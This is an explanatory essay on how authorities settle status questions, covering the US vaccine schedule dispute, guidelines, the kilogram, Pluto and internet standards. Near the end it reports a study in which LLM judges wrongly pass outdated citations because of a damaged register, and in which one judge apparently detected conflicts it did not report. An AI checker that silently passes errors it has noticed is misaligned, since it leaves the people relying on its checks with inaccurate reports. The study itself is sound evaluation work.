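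Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, argues that even if AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly, its output might lack the authority of law, because that authority may depend on people deliberating and making moral judgments in the first person. But Hart's theory suggests that if a country's officials came to accept a model's rulings as final, those rulings would be law there, just as a bad statute is law. Whether anyone ought to respect them would still be an open question. Something similar could happen on a small scale in arbitration, where AI-driven platforms already exist. If two companies agreed in advance to accept a model's award, and the courts would enforce it, the award would settle what one owed the other.

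Posner worries about close calls, where the law supports either result equally well and greater accuracy can't decide the case. "I want a human to flip the coin," the University of Chicago Law School quotes him as saying. His reason is that people can then argue about the decision. In such a case there is no correct answer for a model to find in advance, and the parties need a decision from someone with the standing to make it.

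## Clinical guidelines: two competing childhood vaccine schedules

From 1995 until 2024, American parents and doctors had a single schedule for childhood vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published it every year, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for children's doctors, endorsed it. The CDC and AAP now publish separate schedules.

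The split began in June 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the expert panel that advises the CDC on vaccines, and appointed replacements. In December, the new panel voted 8 to 3 to stop routinely recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for infants whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. Parents would decide with a doctor whether and when to start. For infants who skipped the dose at birth, the federal health department (HHS) press release *CDC Adopts Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Immunization for Infants* suggested waiting at least two months.

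On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, made much larger changes without consulting the panel. His new schedule cut the number of vaccines recommended for every child from 17 to 11. Hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus, influenza and meningococcal vaccines stayed on the schedule, but only for high-risk children or under "shared clinical decision-making", in which a family and a doctor decide together and neither choice is the default. HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) explained that the United States had recommended more childhood vaccines than any of 20 peer nations, and that officials thought a shorter list would help rebuild public trust.

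The AAP kept its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases. Twelve other medical and health groups endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). By 20 January, 27 states and Washington, D.C. had announced they would follow the AAP's guidance.

### What the court suspended

The AAP and other medical groups had already sued over Kennedy's earlier changes and added the January schedule to the case. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the schedule, three of the new panel's votes and the appointments of 13 of its members (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Murphy found that the medical groups were likely to win, but the order is preliminary and the case continues.

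Murphy's main objection to the schedule was that the CDC had bypassed ACIP. Several federal statutes tie benefits, including free vaccines under private insurance and Medicaid, to the panel's recommendations. Murphy reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to name the panel if the CDC's director could ignore it. This is an inference, since no statute specifically governs the schedule's publication, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The panel cannot act alone either, because its recommendations affect insurance only once the director adopts them. The government's *Defendants’ Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) quotes a description of the recommendations as "not self-effectuating" for this reason. On Murphy's reading, the panel and the director share constitutive authority over what the CDC recommends.

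The government also argued that courts could not review the schedule because it was only advice. At a hearing, Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring "measles lunches" at which people would catch the disease. The government's lawyer said no. Murphy disagreed, because Congress had authorised the health secretary to help states prevent disease, and a court can examine whether a policy could reasonably be expected to do that. An agency's discretion over what to recommend, however wide, does not extend to facts such as whether measles is infectious.

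The CDC then restored an older schedule. The Congressional Research Service dates it to May 2025, while *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*, from the hospital association MHA, dates it to 2 July 2025. Both dates are before the December vote, so the routine hepatitis B vaccine dose at birth is back in effect.

In August President Trump issued a third list by executive order. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) recommends 11 immunisations for all children and leaves hepatitis B vaccination to high-risk groups and shared decisions, much as the January schedule did. The order directs agencies to advance the list as far as the law allows, but it creates no legally enforceable rights. In *Trump Administration Issues Sweeping Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026), the pharmacy association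 AMCP doubts that the president can bypass the advisory process Congress has approved. The federal government therefore has two sets of recommendations, one from the CDC and one from the president.

According to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, the government appealed only to reinstate its 13 appointees, not to reverse the suspension of the schedule or the votes. The appeals court heard the case on 6 October. The panel had not met since the March ruling, and its chief defender in court said it could not resume work until the order on appointments was lifted. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a California federal judge has let a coalition of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts.

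### Does my child need the hepatitis B vaccine?

A parent who asks this could mean at least five things. The table shows the position in October 2026 for a healthy newborn whose mother tested negative.

| Question | Who settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the CDC recommend? | The CDC's director and ACIP, subject to the courts | Routine vaccination from birth |
| What does the AAP recommend? | The AAP | Routine vaccination from birth |
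| Does the child need it for school? | The state | Yes in most states, with exemptions that vary |
| Must insurance cover it? | Congress, which refers to ACIP's recommendations | Yes, free of charge under most private plans |
| Would it do the child more good than harm? | Nobody | Very probably, though the value of a dose at birth is more open to argument |

The first four are status questions, but the answers matter to different people. A CDC recommendation obliges most private insurers to pay for a vaccine, because the law requires them to cover vaccines with an ACIP recommendation "in effect", but it does not oblige any parent to vaccinate. The AAP has no such power. It settles only what the AAP recommends, unless a body with legal power adopts its schedule. If a state health department writes the AAP's list into its rules, the AAP's recommendation helps make an answer about that state's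 law correct.

Vaccine requirements for school vary by state. New York has long required the hepatitis B vaccine, while South Dakota has not. AMCP reports that, as of March 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had rejected at least part of the federal guidance, while Florida, Iowa and New Hampshire had advanced bills to reduce or end school requirements. A family that moves can therefore face a new requirement even though the child's health has not changed.

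The effect on insurance coverage is hard to determine. If the January schedule had stayed in force, the hepatitis B vaccine would have moved to the shared decision-making category. The health department promised that insurers would still have to cover every vaccine on the schedule, but the Congressional Research Service found signs that some insurers had not consistently covered vaccines in that category. Children on Medicaid and uninsured children get vaccines through a federal programme, Vaccines for Children. ACIP controls the programme's vaccine list through separate resolutions, which the January schedule did not change.

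The fifth question is about merits. The CDC has long estimated that about 90% of infants who catch hepatitis B at birth develop a chronic infection, and that about a quarter of people chronically infected in childhood die early of cirrhosis or liver cancer. The vaccine is highly effective at preventing infection. Its most serious known side effect, a severe allergic reaction, occurs about once in a million doses. These figures make a strong case for vaccinating at some point in childhood.

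They are less help in deciding whether a baby whose mother tested negative should have the first dose at birth or two months later. A birth dose probably gives that baby little extra protection, because the most likely source of infection, an infected mother, is missing. But tests are sometimes wrong, hospitals lose results, a mother can catch the virus after the test, and a grandparent in the household may carry it without knowing. Vaccinating every baby at birth protects the babies in these cases, whom nobody can identify in advance. A parent may reasonably care most about their own baby, and so weigh the birth dose differently from a public health agency, which has to consider millions.

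### From evidence to a recommendation

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations about what to do for a certain kind of patient. The usual process at ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory panel, takes at least several months. A working group of panel members, CDC staff and outside experts gathers studies on a vaccine, usually meeting about once a month. It rates how certain the evidence is, then uses a framework to consider benefits, harms, costs, feasibility and what patients want. It presents the analysis in public and drafts a recommendation. The full panel votes, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt the result.

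Grading separates the strength of the evidence from the strength of the advice. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that makes recommendations on screening and other preventive care, gives an A when it is highly certain that a service has a substantial net benefit. Grade B means a smaller benefit or less certainty. Grade C means doctors should offer the service selectively, and grade D means they should not offer it. An I means the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms, so the panel recommends neither for nor against the service.

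A recommendation depends both on the evidence and on how much somebody decides each outcome matters. Before vaccination, for example, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had a similar burden of rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In Denmark it put more than a thousand children in hospital each year but killed about one every five years. The Danish programme aims to prevent death and lasting harm, so Denmark left the vaccine out. The other three countries gave weight to preventing hospital stays and recommended it for every child.

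In the United States, rotavirus caused 55,000 to 70,000 hospital stays and 20 to 60 deaths a year among children under five before the vaccine arrived in 2006. The vaccine can cause a bowel obstruction in somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. Studies that the Congressional Research Service reviewed estimate that it prevents between 128 and 1,142 hospital stays for every one it causes. An American who accepted all these figures could still prefer the Danish policy if they cared only about deaths and lasting harm, but they would still have to account for the 20 to 60 deaths a year.

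The January assessment relied heavily on the comparison with Denmark. It also appealed to informed consent and public trust, which are values a reasonable panel could consider, but its evidence review had failings. The Congressional Research Service found that the assessment cited no evidence that moving vaccines to shared decision-making would increase trust or uptake, and that it included little about the burden of these diseases in the United States.

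The panel's final vote settles what it recommends, whether the vote is unanimous or 8 to 3. But an 8 to 3 vote is weaker evidence about the vaccine than a unanimous one, and its weight depends on who voted and what they had read. Murphy found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the panel's fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

### When following a guideline protects a doctor

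Guidelines enter the law mainly through the standard of care, which is the care the law expects from a competent doctor. A doctor who injures a patient by falling below this standard is liable for negligence.

The classic English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had given him no muscle relaxant and little physical restraint, and doctors disagreed about whether to use either. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

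Under *Bolam*, the profession comes close to having constitutive authority over what counts as negligence. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) set a limit. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the hospital. But it held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to happen rarely.

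Many American states have a similar rule for cases where doctors disagree. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a case about nerve damage after leg surgery, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court protected doctors who follow a course of treatment that a considerable number of respected professionals support. American courts have occasionally rejected the profession's standard practice too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma because her eye doctors, like others at the time, did not routinely test patients under 40. The Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless.

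Suppose that in February 2026, while the January schedule was in force, one doctor gave a newborn the hepatitis B vaccine and another advised the parents to wait. The doctor who vaccinated could cite the AAP and would be safe under either *Bolam* or *Jones*. The one who advised waiting could cite the CDC, but the schedule's official status alone does not show that a considerable number of respected doctors agree with it. The AAFP, the family doctors' association, noted that no medical organisation had endorsed the revised schedule. This doctor would therefore need professional support from elsewhere, perhaps from countries that vaccinate only high-risk newborns.

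The CDC's schedule also affects liability more directly. A federal programme compensates people injured by certain vaccines and shields doctors and manufacturers from many lawsuits. It covers only vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. When the AAP published its own schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned that recommendations diverging from the CDC's list would not have this protection. Murphy left open how much a move to shared decision-making would affect doctors' liability, but held that the schedule plainly has legal consequences.

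### Thirty-one million new patients

Some diagnoses, like treatment recommendations, depend on a decision. On 13 November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. (The first number is the pressure when the heart beats, the second is the pressure between beats, and reaching either is enough for the diagnosis.) Muntner and colleagues (2018), in *Potential U.S. Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline*, estimated that the change raised the share of American adults classified as having high blood pressure from 32% to 46%, or by about 31 million people.

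A woman whose blood pressure averaged 134/78 had "prehypertension" on 12 November and "stage 1 hypertension" two days later, though her arteries and her risk of a stroke had not changed. Her diagnosis also depended on where she lived, because European cardiologists kept the threshold at 140/90. The two organisations could settle the status question of whether she had hypertension under the American definition, but not what her blood pressure was, which still had to be measured.

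Among people aged 40 to 69, the risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease roughly doubles with every 20-point rise in the first number in a blood pressure reading, starting from about 115. Because the risk rises smoothly, with no natural boundary, the committee had to choose a point at which the label would do more good than harm. It relied partly on SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 Americans at high risk of heart disease, in which aiming for a first number below 120 instead of below 140 cut major cardiovascular events by about a quarter.

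The choice of threshold could still be a bad one. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse it, partly because it thought the guideline gave too much weight to SPRINT and too little to the harms of treatment. A definition can't settle that dispute, because it is about the threshold's merits. The new threshold also changed treatment less than the headline figure suggests. Muntner and colleagues estimated that the share of adults for whom guidelines recommended medication rose only from 34% to 36%, since the new guideline advised most newly diagnosed people to start with diet and exercise.

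### When the experts disagree

Raz thought that an expert's word should replace a layperson's own reasons, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed this idea, called pre-emption, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She thinks pre-emption is justified when people have good reason to believe that an authority is more likely than they are to reach the truth. Someone who keeps weighing their own reasons against the authority's word will sometimes overrule it, usually wrongly.

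The rival, total-evidence view is that an expert's word is one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows. Jennifer Lackey, who thinks of experts as advisers, objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an expert is badly wrong. Zagzebski can reply that they should still watch for signs that the authority is untrustworthy. But sometimes the clearest sign is that the authority has said something absurd, and people need their own reasons on the matter to recognise that.

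In ordinary cases the two views recommend nearly the same thing. Suppose a parent begins undecided, an expert body is right 95% of the time, and the parent's own independent reading of the evidence is right 60% of the time. If they disagree, the experts' record gives odds of 19 to 1 for their answer, and the parent's reading gives odds of 3 to 2 against it. Together, these make the experts' answer about 93% likely to be right. A parent who weighs both properly will follow the experts, with slightly less confidence than one who lets them pre-empt. In practice, the dispute is therefore about how badly people weigh evidence. If parents greatly overrate their own reading, as many people do, pre-emption is the safer policy.

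When two expert bodies disagree, as the CDC and the AAP did in February 2026, their opinions cancel out if they are equally reliable and independent, and the parent's own weak reading decides the answer. Pre-emption doesn't solve this problem, because Zagzebski's parent must first judge which body is more trustworthy. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) lists sources of evidence the parent can use, such as track records, interests and the agreement of other experts.

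There is plenty of such evidence in this case. The CDC had bypassed its usual review, and no medical organisation endorsed the resulting schedule. But Kennedy called the AAP's schedule "corporate-friendly", and a conflict of interest would be a fair reason to discount its advice. The twelve groups that endorsed the AAP's schedule should count as twelve opinions only if each reviewed the evidence for itself. On balance, the AAP looked like the better guide to the evidence. The total-evidence view explains why more directly, but pre-emption can support the same conclusion if its first step includes these facts.

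Neither view handles the disagreement over values well. If a parent knows that the two bodies agree on the risks but disagree about how much weight informed consent deserves, the parent does not need to work out which body is more reliable, because expertise in vaccines doesn't give anyone a better claim to rank the parent's priorities.

Since March, the CDC and the AAP have agreed about hepatitis B again. This settles what the CDC recommends but hardly strengthens the medical case, because the CDC restored its advice to comply with a court order that was mainly about procedure. The restored recommendation is evidence of what the earlier panel concluded from the studies it had reviewed, but it doesn't indicate that the CDC's present leaders have changed their minds.

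Benjamin Lange applies the dispute to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (October 2025). He argues that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as "artificial epistemic authorities", and asks whether their output should replace a user's own reasons. He thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger here. Users often cannot see how a system reached its answer, its mistakes may look like its successes, and people who rely on it can lose the skills to check it, which makes them rely on it more. Lange therefore prefers a total-evidence view, which treats the output as one reason among others. He hopes this will preserve users' expertise and give human oversight a purpose, though he concedes that it is demanding in practice.

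The vaccine case supports Lange in one respect. A parent who let a model's "yes, at birth" replace every other consideration might never learn that official bodies disagreed, or mention that the baby's grandmother has hepatitis B. But a tired parent of a newborn is also poorly placed to weigh the total evidence. A model can make this easier by listing what each body recommends, why they differ, and which facts about the family would change the answer.

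### Grading models against a guideline

On Lange's view, deference to a model depends on its reliability, which someone has to measure. Medical tests of language models often measure it by comparing the models' answers with an official guideline. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, *JMIR AI*, 2026) is the most comprehensive such test of preventive care. It covers all 142 recommendations on the Preventive Services Task Force's website in May 2025 and 35 models, 28 of them tested in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three in both rounds.

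For each recommendation, GPT-4o wrote a question from an imaginary patient covered by that recommendation. In one example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks about screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The prompt also included a statement that the patient wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice. GPT-4.1 mini then judged twice whether each answer matched the Task Force's recommendation, and the main results include only answers that got the same judgment both times.

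| Test | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, plain question | 67% | 88% |
| Worst model, plain question | 45% | 50% |
| Best result when asked to reason step by step | Not tested | 96% |
| Best model, asked to assign the Task Force's grade | 86% | 94% |

In most mismatches, the model avoided a definite recommendation rather than recommending the opposite. Removing the words about hypothetical advice did not change the best model's score. Asking a follow-up question raised it to 91%, while giving the model worked examples lowered it slightly, to 86%.

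These scores measure how well a model's advice matches the Task Force's position. That is useful because the Task Force reviews evidence carefully and most private insurers must cover services it grades A or B. But the imaginary patients asked whether they *should* have a test, which is a merits question, and the study marked the answers against a status fact. Only the grading task was directly about something the Task Force settles.

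The difference matters most for the 58 recommendations (41% of the total) with an I grade, which means the Task Force found the evidence insufficient. A model that recommends one of these services departs from the guideline, but nobody has shown that its advice is bad. For an A-grade service, a vague answer could lead a patient to miss a valuable test, yet a single percentage counts both mismatches equally.

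The study could not detect some errors. Every imaginary patient belonged to the group that the recommendation covered, so a model that gave the same advice to everyone would not have lost marks. The high agreement between the two rounds of judging shows that GPT-4.1 mini was consistent, but it could have made the same mistake in both. The 2026 round used the recommendations from May 2025, so a model that correctly reported a later revision would have lost a mark.

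Scoring a model by its agreement with a guideline can reward advice that turns out to be wrong. In 2016 the Task Force gave a B grade to daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. Large trials then found a smaller benefit than expected, largely offset by bleeding. In 2022 the Task Force lowered the grade to a C for people aged 40 to 59 and recommended against starting aspirin at 60 or over. In 2017, a model that recommended aspirin to a suitable 55-year-old would have matched the guideline, while one that warned that bleeding might cancel out the benefit would have lost a mark, even though later trials largely supported the warning.

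## Technical standards: internet protocols, the kilogram and the planets

From 1889 until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. The cylinder's mass was therefore exactly one kilogram by definition, whereas a guideline panel's advice about aspirin can be wrong. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept the cylinder in a safe with six official copies, and many countries had copies of their own. The United States periodically sent its copy, K20, back to the BIPM for recalibration, as Kubarych and Abbott describe.

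The Bureau rarely used the cylinder, because handling wears metal away. When it compared the cylinder with the official copies, most of the copies had become heavier relative to it, by an average of about 50 micrograms over a century, according to NIST, the US measurement institute. NIST adds that the cylinder may have been losing mass instead, and thinks a combination of the two is most likely. Either way, the copies no longer matched the kilogram, because the cylinder defined it. If the cylinder had lost 50 micrograms of metal, the mass in kilograms of everything else in the universe would have risen by 50 parts in a billion.

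The definition did not stop the cylinder from changing. In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about the bar in Paris that once defined the metre. The bar's length fixed what "one metre" meant, but heating the bar would still have made it longer. Whether the cylinder had lost atoms was also a physical question, which no definition could answer. A cleaning in 2014 removed about 17 µg of dirt from the cylinder, and the Bureau took its mass after cleaning to be exactly one kilogram.

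Nobody used the cylinder between 1992 and 2014. The Bureau calibrated countries' standards against working copies, which gradually lost mass. By 2014 the Bureau was reporting masses 35 µg too high. CIPM (2015), a recommendation from the committee that supervises the Bureau, noted that the Bureau would correct certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013. Those certificates were wrong even though the Bureau held the only object that defined the kilogram.

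### What the new definition leaves to measurement

Resolution 1 of the CGPM (2018), in which the General Conference on Weights and Measures revised the international system of units, ended the cylinder's special role. Since 20 May 2019 the Planck constant *h*, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, has had an exact value:

h = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹

A vote can choose the unit in which people express a constant of nature, but it can't change the constant itself. The speed of light and a frequency of the caesium atom already determine the metre and the second, so choosing a number for the Planck constant sets the size of the kilogram. Doubling that number would have halved the kilogram. The conference chose a number that kept the new kilogram as close to the old one as experiments allowed.

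A laboratory can now measure a mass without reference to any particular object. It can use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force measured using electrical standards that depend on *h*. Or it can take a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, work out how many atoms it contains, and use *h* to calculate the mass of each atom. These measurements can be wrong, as can measurements of the old cylinder.

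| Quantity | Before 20 May 2019 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the cylinder | Exactly 1 kg | Measured |
| Planck constant in standard units | Measured | Exact |
| Temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist | Exactly 273.16 kelvin | Measured |

Laboratories still disagree slightly about the kilogram. Until their results agree more closely, an international committee sets a consensus value for everyone to use, based on comparisons of those results. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025). Since 1 March 2026, the consensus value for the mass of the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram has been 12 µg below one kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 µg.

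According to CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), the average of the last three comparisons was 14.9 µg below one kilogram. The previous consensus was 7 µg below, and the committee limited the change to 5 µg to keep the world's mass scale stable, so the new consensus is 12 µg below. Laboratories should use that value, but a physicist who wants the best estimate of the cylinder's mass from those comparisons should say about 15 µg below. The committee has constitutive authority over which value laboratories should use, but only evidential authority over the cylinder's mass. Its choice is sensible because the 3 µg difference is well within the uncertainty, and most users of weights would rather have a steady scale.

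### A vote on Pluto

On 24 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world's main professional body for astronomers, voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" (IAU 2006, press release). Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the IAU reclassified it as a "dwarf planet". The question had become urgent because astronomers kept finding similar bodies. One of them, Eris, has about a third more mass than Pluto (Pearson 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*).

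The vote did not change Pluto itself. NASA had launched the New Horizons probe towards it in January 2006, when Pluto was still a planet. Its reclassification as a dwarf planet required no change to the probe's course, and the probe flew past in July 2015.

*Pluto Demoted* reported at the time that only 424 astronomers took part in the vote. Alan Stern, who led the New Horizons mission, complained that this was less than 5% of the world's astronomers. That is a good objection to citing the vote as evidence of what astronomers thought, but it does not show that the definition failed to take effect, since the IAU's rules let the members present decide. The members present also voted 237 to 157 to make Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects, and rejected the name "Plutonian objects" for it by 186 to 183.

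The IAU said its definition was for its own usage. In 2007, New Mexico's House of Representatives passed a measure declaring Pluto a planet whenever it passes over the state's night skies. On 28 April 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a US Senate committee that he wanted to "Make Pluto a Planet Again". Neither the measure nor the testimony changed the IAU's classification. Only the IAU can change its definition, though NASA could adopt its own.

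Astronomers still disagree about the merits of the IAU's definition. Stern said it "stinks, for technical reasons", and others found it ambiguous. Pearson reports that many who are reluctant to reverse it worry that a definition broad enough for Pluto would admit dozens of other worlds, perhaps including the Moon. Mike Brown, the astronomer who led the discovery of Eris, argues in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* (2026) that nostalgia would drive a reversal more than science would.

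In *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish*, Wong (2026) compares the dispute to biological classification and argues that history helps mark out natural categories. If planets form a natural category, a vote could be wrong about which bodies belong to it, just as zoologists could not make whales fish by voting. "Planet" would then have a status sense, which the IAU settles for its own usage, and a merits sense, which it can only try to get right. Someone who thinks all such categories are conventions would say that a definition can be more or less useful but never false. Both sides can agree that Pluto is currently a dwarf planet under the IAU's definition.

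### Replaced or only updated

Internet standards change much more often than the definition of the kilogram. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation of engineers, publishes many of the rules that computers follow when they exchange data. These rules appear in numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs), although not every RFC is a standard. The text of an RFC never changes after publication, so the IETF changes a rule by publishing another RFC, with a note at the top on how it affects older ones.

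If a new RFC "obsoletes" an old one, it replaces it entirely. RFC 821 specified in 1982 how computers pass email to each other. RFC 2821 replaced it in 2001, and RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 in 2008. If the new RFC only "updates" the old one, it amends or adds to it, and the old one stays in force. RFC 2119 defines words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" for use in other standards, and RFC 8174 updates it by explaining that the words have these special meanings only in capital letters. An engineer who mistook this update for a replacement would discard the definitions, while one who overlooked it might treat every ordinary "must" as a formal requirement.

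Whether a mail server conforms to the current email standard is a status question, settled by the text in force, while whether the standard is good is a merits question. The basic email protocol does not check that a message really comes from the address it gives, so a fully conforming server can pass on a forgery. The standard, RFC 5321, calls email sent this way "inherently insecure". Engineers have since added separate standards for checking senders, but a server that doesn't use them does not violate RFC 5321.

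### When browser makers stopped following the text

Hart thought that a legal system's ultimate rule exists because officials accept it. Technical standards depend on acceptance even more directly, since companies can usually ignore them without breaking the law. This happened with HTML, the language of web pages.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the main HTML standards of the late 1990s. It then turned to a stricter language, XHTML, under which a single syntax error could stop a page from displaying. Its planned second version would not have been compatible with existing pages. In 2004 the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but the W3C rejected the idea. Mozilla, Opera and Apple set up a rival group, the WHATWG, to write the specification they wanted. The W3C adopted the group's work as the starting point for a new version of HTML in 2007 and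 gave up on the second version of XHTML in 2009.

For several years afterwards, both organisations published HTML standards that sometimes conflicted. HTML has a "cite" element for marking references to books, films and other works. The W3C's 2014 standard allowed it to contain a person's name, but the WHATWG's allowed only the title of the work. Anyone asking whether HTML permitted a name there needed to know which organisation's HTML they meant. Browser makers mostly followed the WHATWG, and in 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a separate standard and to recognise the WHATWG's.

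The W3C had followed its own procedures throughout, so its texts were valid W3C standards, but they lost their standing among the companies whose software had to implement them. The loss has no single date, and the 2019 agreement mostly confirmed a change that had already happened. Individual browsers can still be wrong. As long as browser makers generally treat the WHATWG's text as the standard, a browser that displays a page differently from that text has a bug, just as a scorer who misapplies the rule has made a mistake.

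### Checking citations against a damaged record

Some companies use one language model to answer questions about contracts, regulations or standards, and a second, called an *LLM judge*, to check the answers. The judge may also receive a register that lists which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what judges do when the register has gaps.

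They took 48 replacements from the official RFC index. Each test item paired a question about which document specified something on a given date with an answer citing one RFC. The answers were of four matched kinds, which the table illustrates with RFCs from the study and made-up years.

| Kind of answer | Example | Correct? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 2821 for email in 2015 | No | Does the judge notice a replacement? |
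| Control | RFC 5321 for email in 2015 | Yes | Does it accept the replacement? |
| Date control | RFC 2821 for email in 2005 | Yes | Does it check the date, or object to anything old? |
| Decoy | RFC 6810 for a routing protocol in 2020, after RFC 8210 had updated it | Yes | Does it mistake an update for a replacement? |

The judge saw the title, date and abstract of the older and newer documents, minus any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement. In most conditions it also saw the register's line about the cited document. Shah and colleagues then damaged the register by deleting 24 of its 48 replacement records at random, so that it listed those 24 old RFCs as in force. A judge got credit for catching a fault only if it gave replacement as the reason. A computer lookup in the damaged register would have caught none of the 24.

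With a correct register, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, about as many as a lookup would. The next table shows how many they caught of the 24 faults whose replacement was missing from the damaged register.

| Judge | Texts alone | Register: "in force" | Register: "no replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
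| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the damaged register than with no register, and none of them caught a fault with the register's help that they had missed with the texts alone. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem. Gemini accepted a citation of RFC 1142 although it had been given the newer document, titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

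In the third column of numbers, "no replacement recorded" was true, yet judges still caught far fewer faults than they did from the texts alone. A register can therefore mislead them without containing a false statement. Calling the line an unverified note from an automated tagger, or warning that the register might omit replacements, reversed most of this drop for three judges. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but not for Claude after correcting for the number of tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

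The warnings also brought back false alarms. From the texts alone, each judge wrongly described between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys as replaced. With a correct register, Claude made 4 of these errors and the other judges made none. After the warning, GPT-5.5 made 8 and Gemini 6, the same as from the texts alone, while Claude made 7 and Gemma 1. Every decoy that a judge flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer document. Some of these false alarms were defensible. For example, all four judges flagged RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 only updates, but RFC 8210 specifies a newer version of the protocol that an engineer might well prefer to cite.

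The four judges rarely flagged the date controls, but a pilot study showed why the test needs them. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, caught 42 of the 48 faults from the texts but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, because it was flagging old documents regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to 5.

Shah and colleagues later let the judges report that the register and the texts conflicted, in case the original reply format had prevented this. Gemini reported a conflict on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts that it did not mention in its original replies, but there is no such evidence for the other three models.

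A second random deletion produced the same drop in all four judges, but half of its 24 faults were also in the first set, so the two sets cover 36 different replacements. The choice of deletions matters a lot. In the pilot, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts, but in the main test it lost 8 of 17. Shah and colleagues therefore treat comparisons between judges as provisional and do not claim that LLM judges in general defer to registers. They tested only one collection of documents, used abstracts instead of full texts, and deleted entries at random, while gaps in real registers tend to follow patterns, such as leaving out recent changes. RFC replacements are also fairly easy to spot because they often repeat much of the old title and abstract, while an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original. An AI assistant from Claude's developer wrote the test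 software and helped draft the paper, though the answer key came from the publisher of the RFCs.

### How much a silent record should count

The register in this experiment had no authority over the RFCs. RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 because the IETF published it to do so, and deleting a line from a list could not bring the old standard back into force. Similarly, a court's overruling takes effect even if a legal database omits it. An authority settles a document's status, but a record of what the authority did is only evidence of that status, even when the authority keeps the record itself, as with the Bureau's mistaken certificates.

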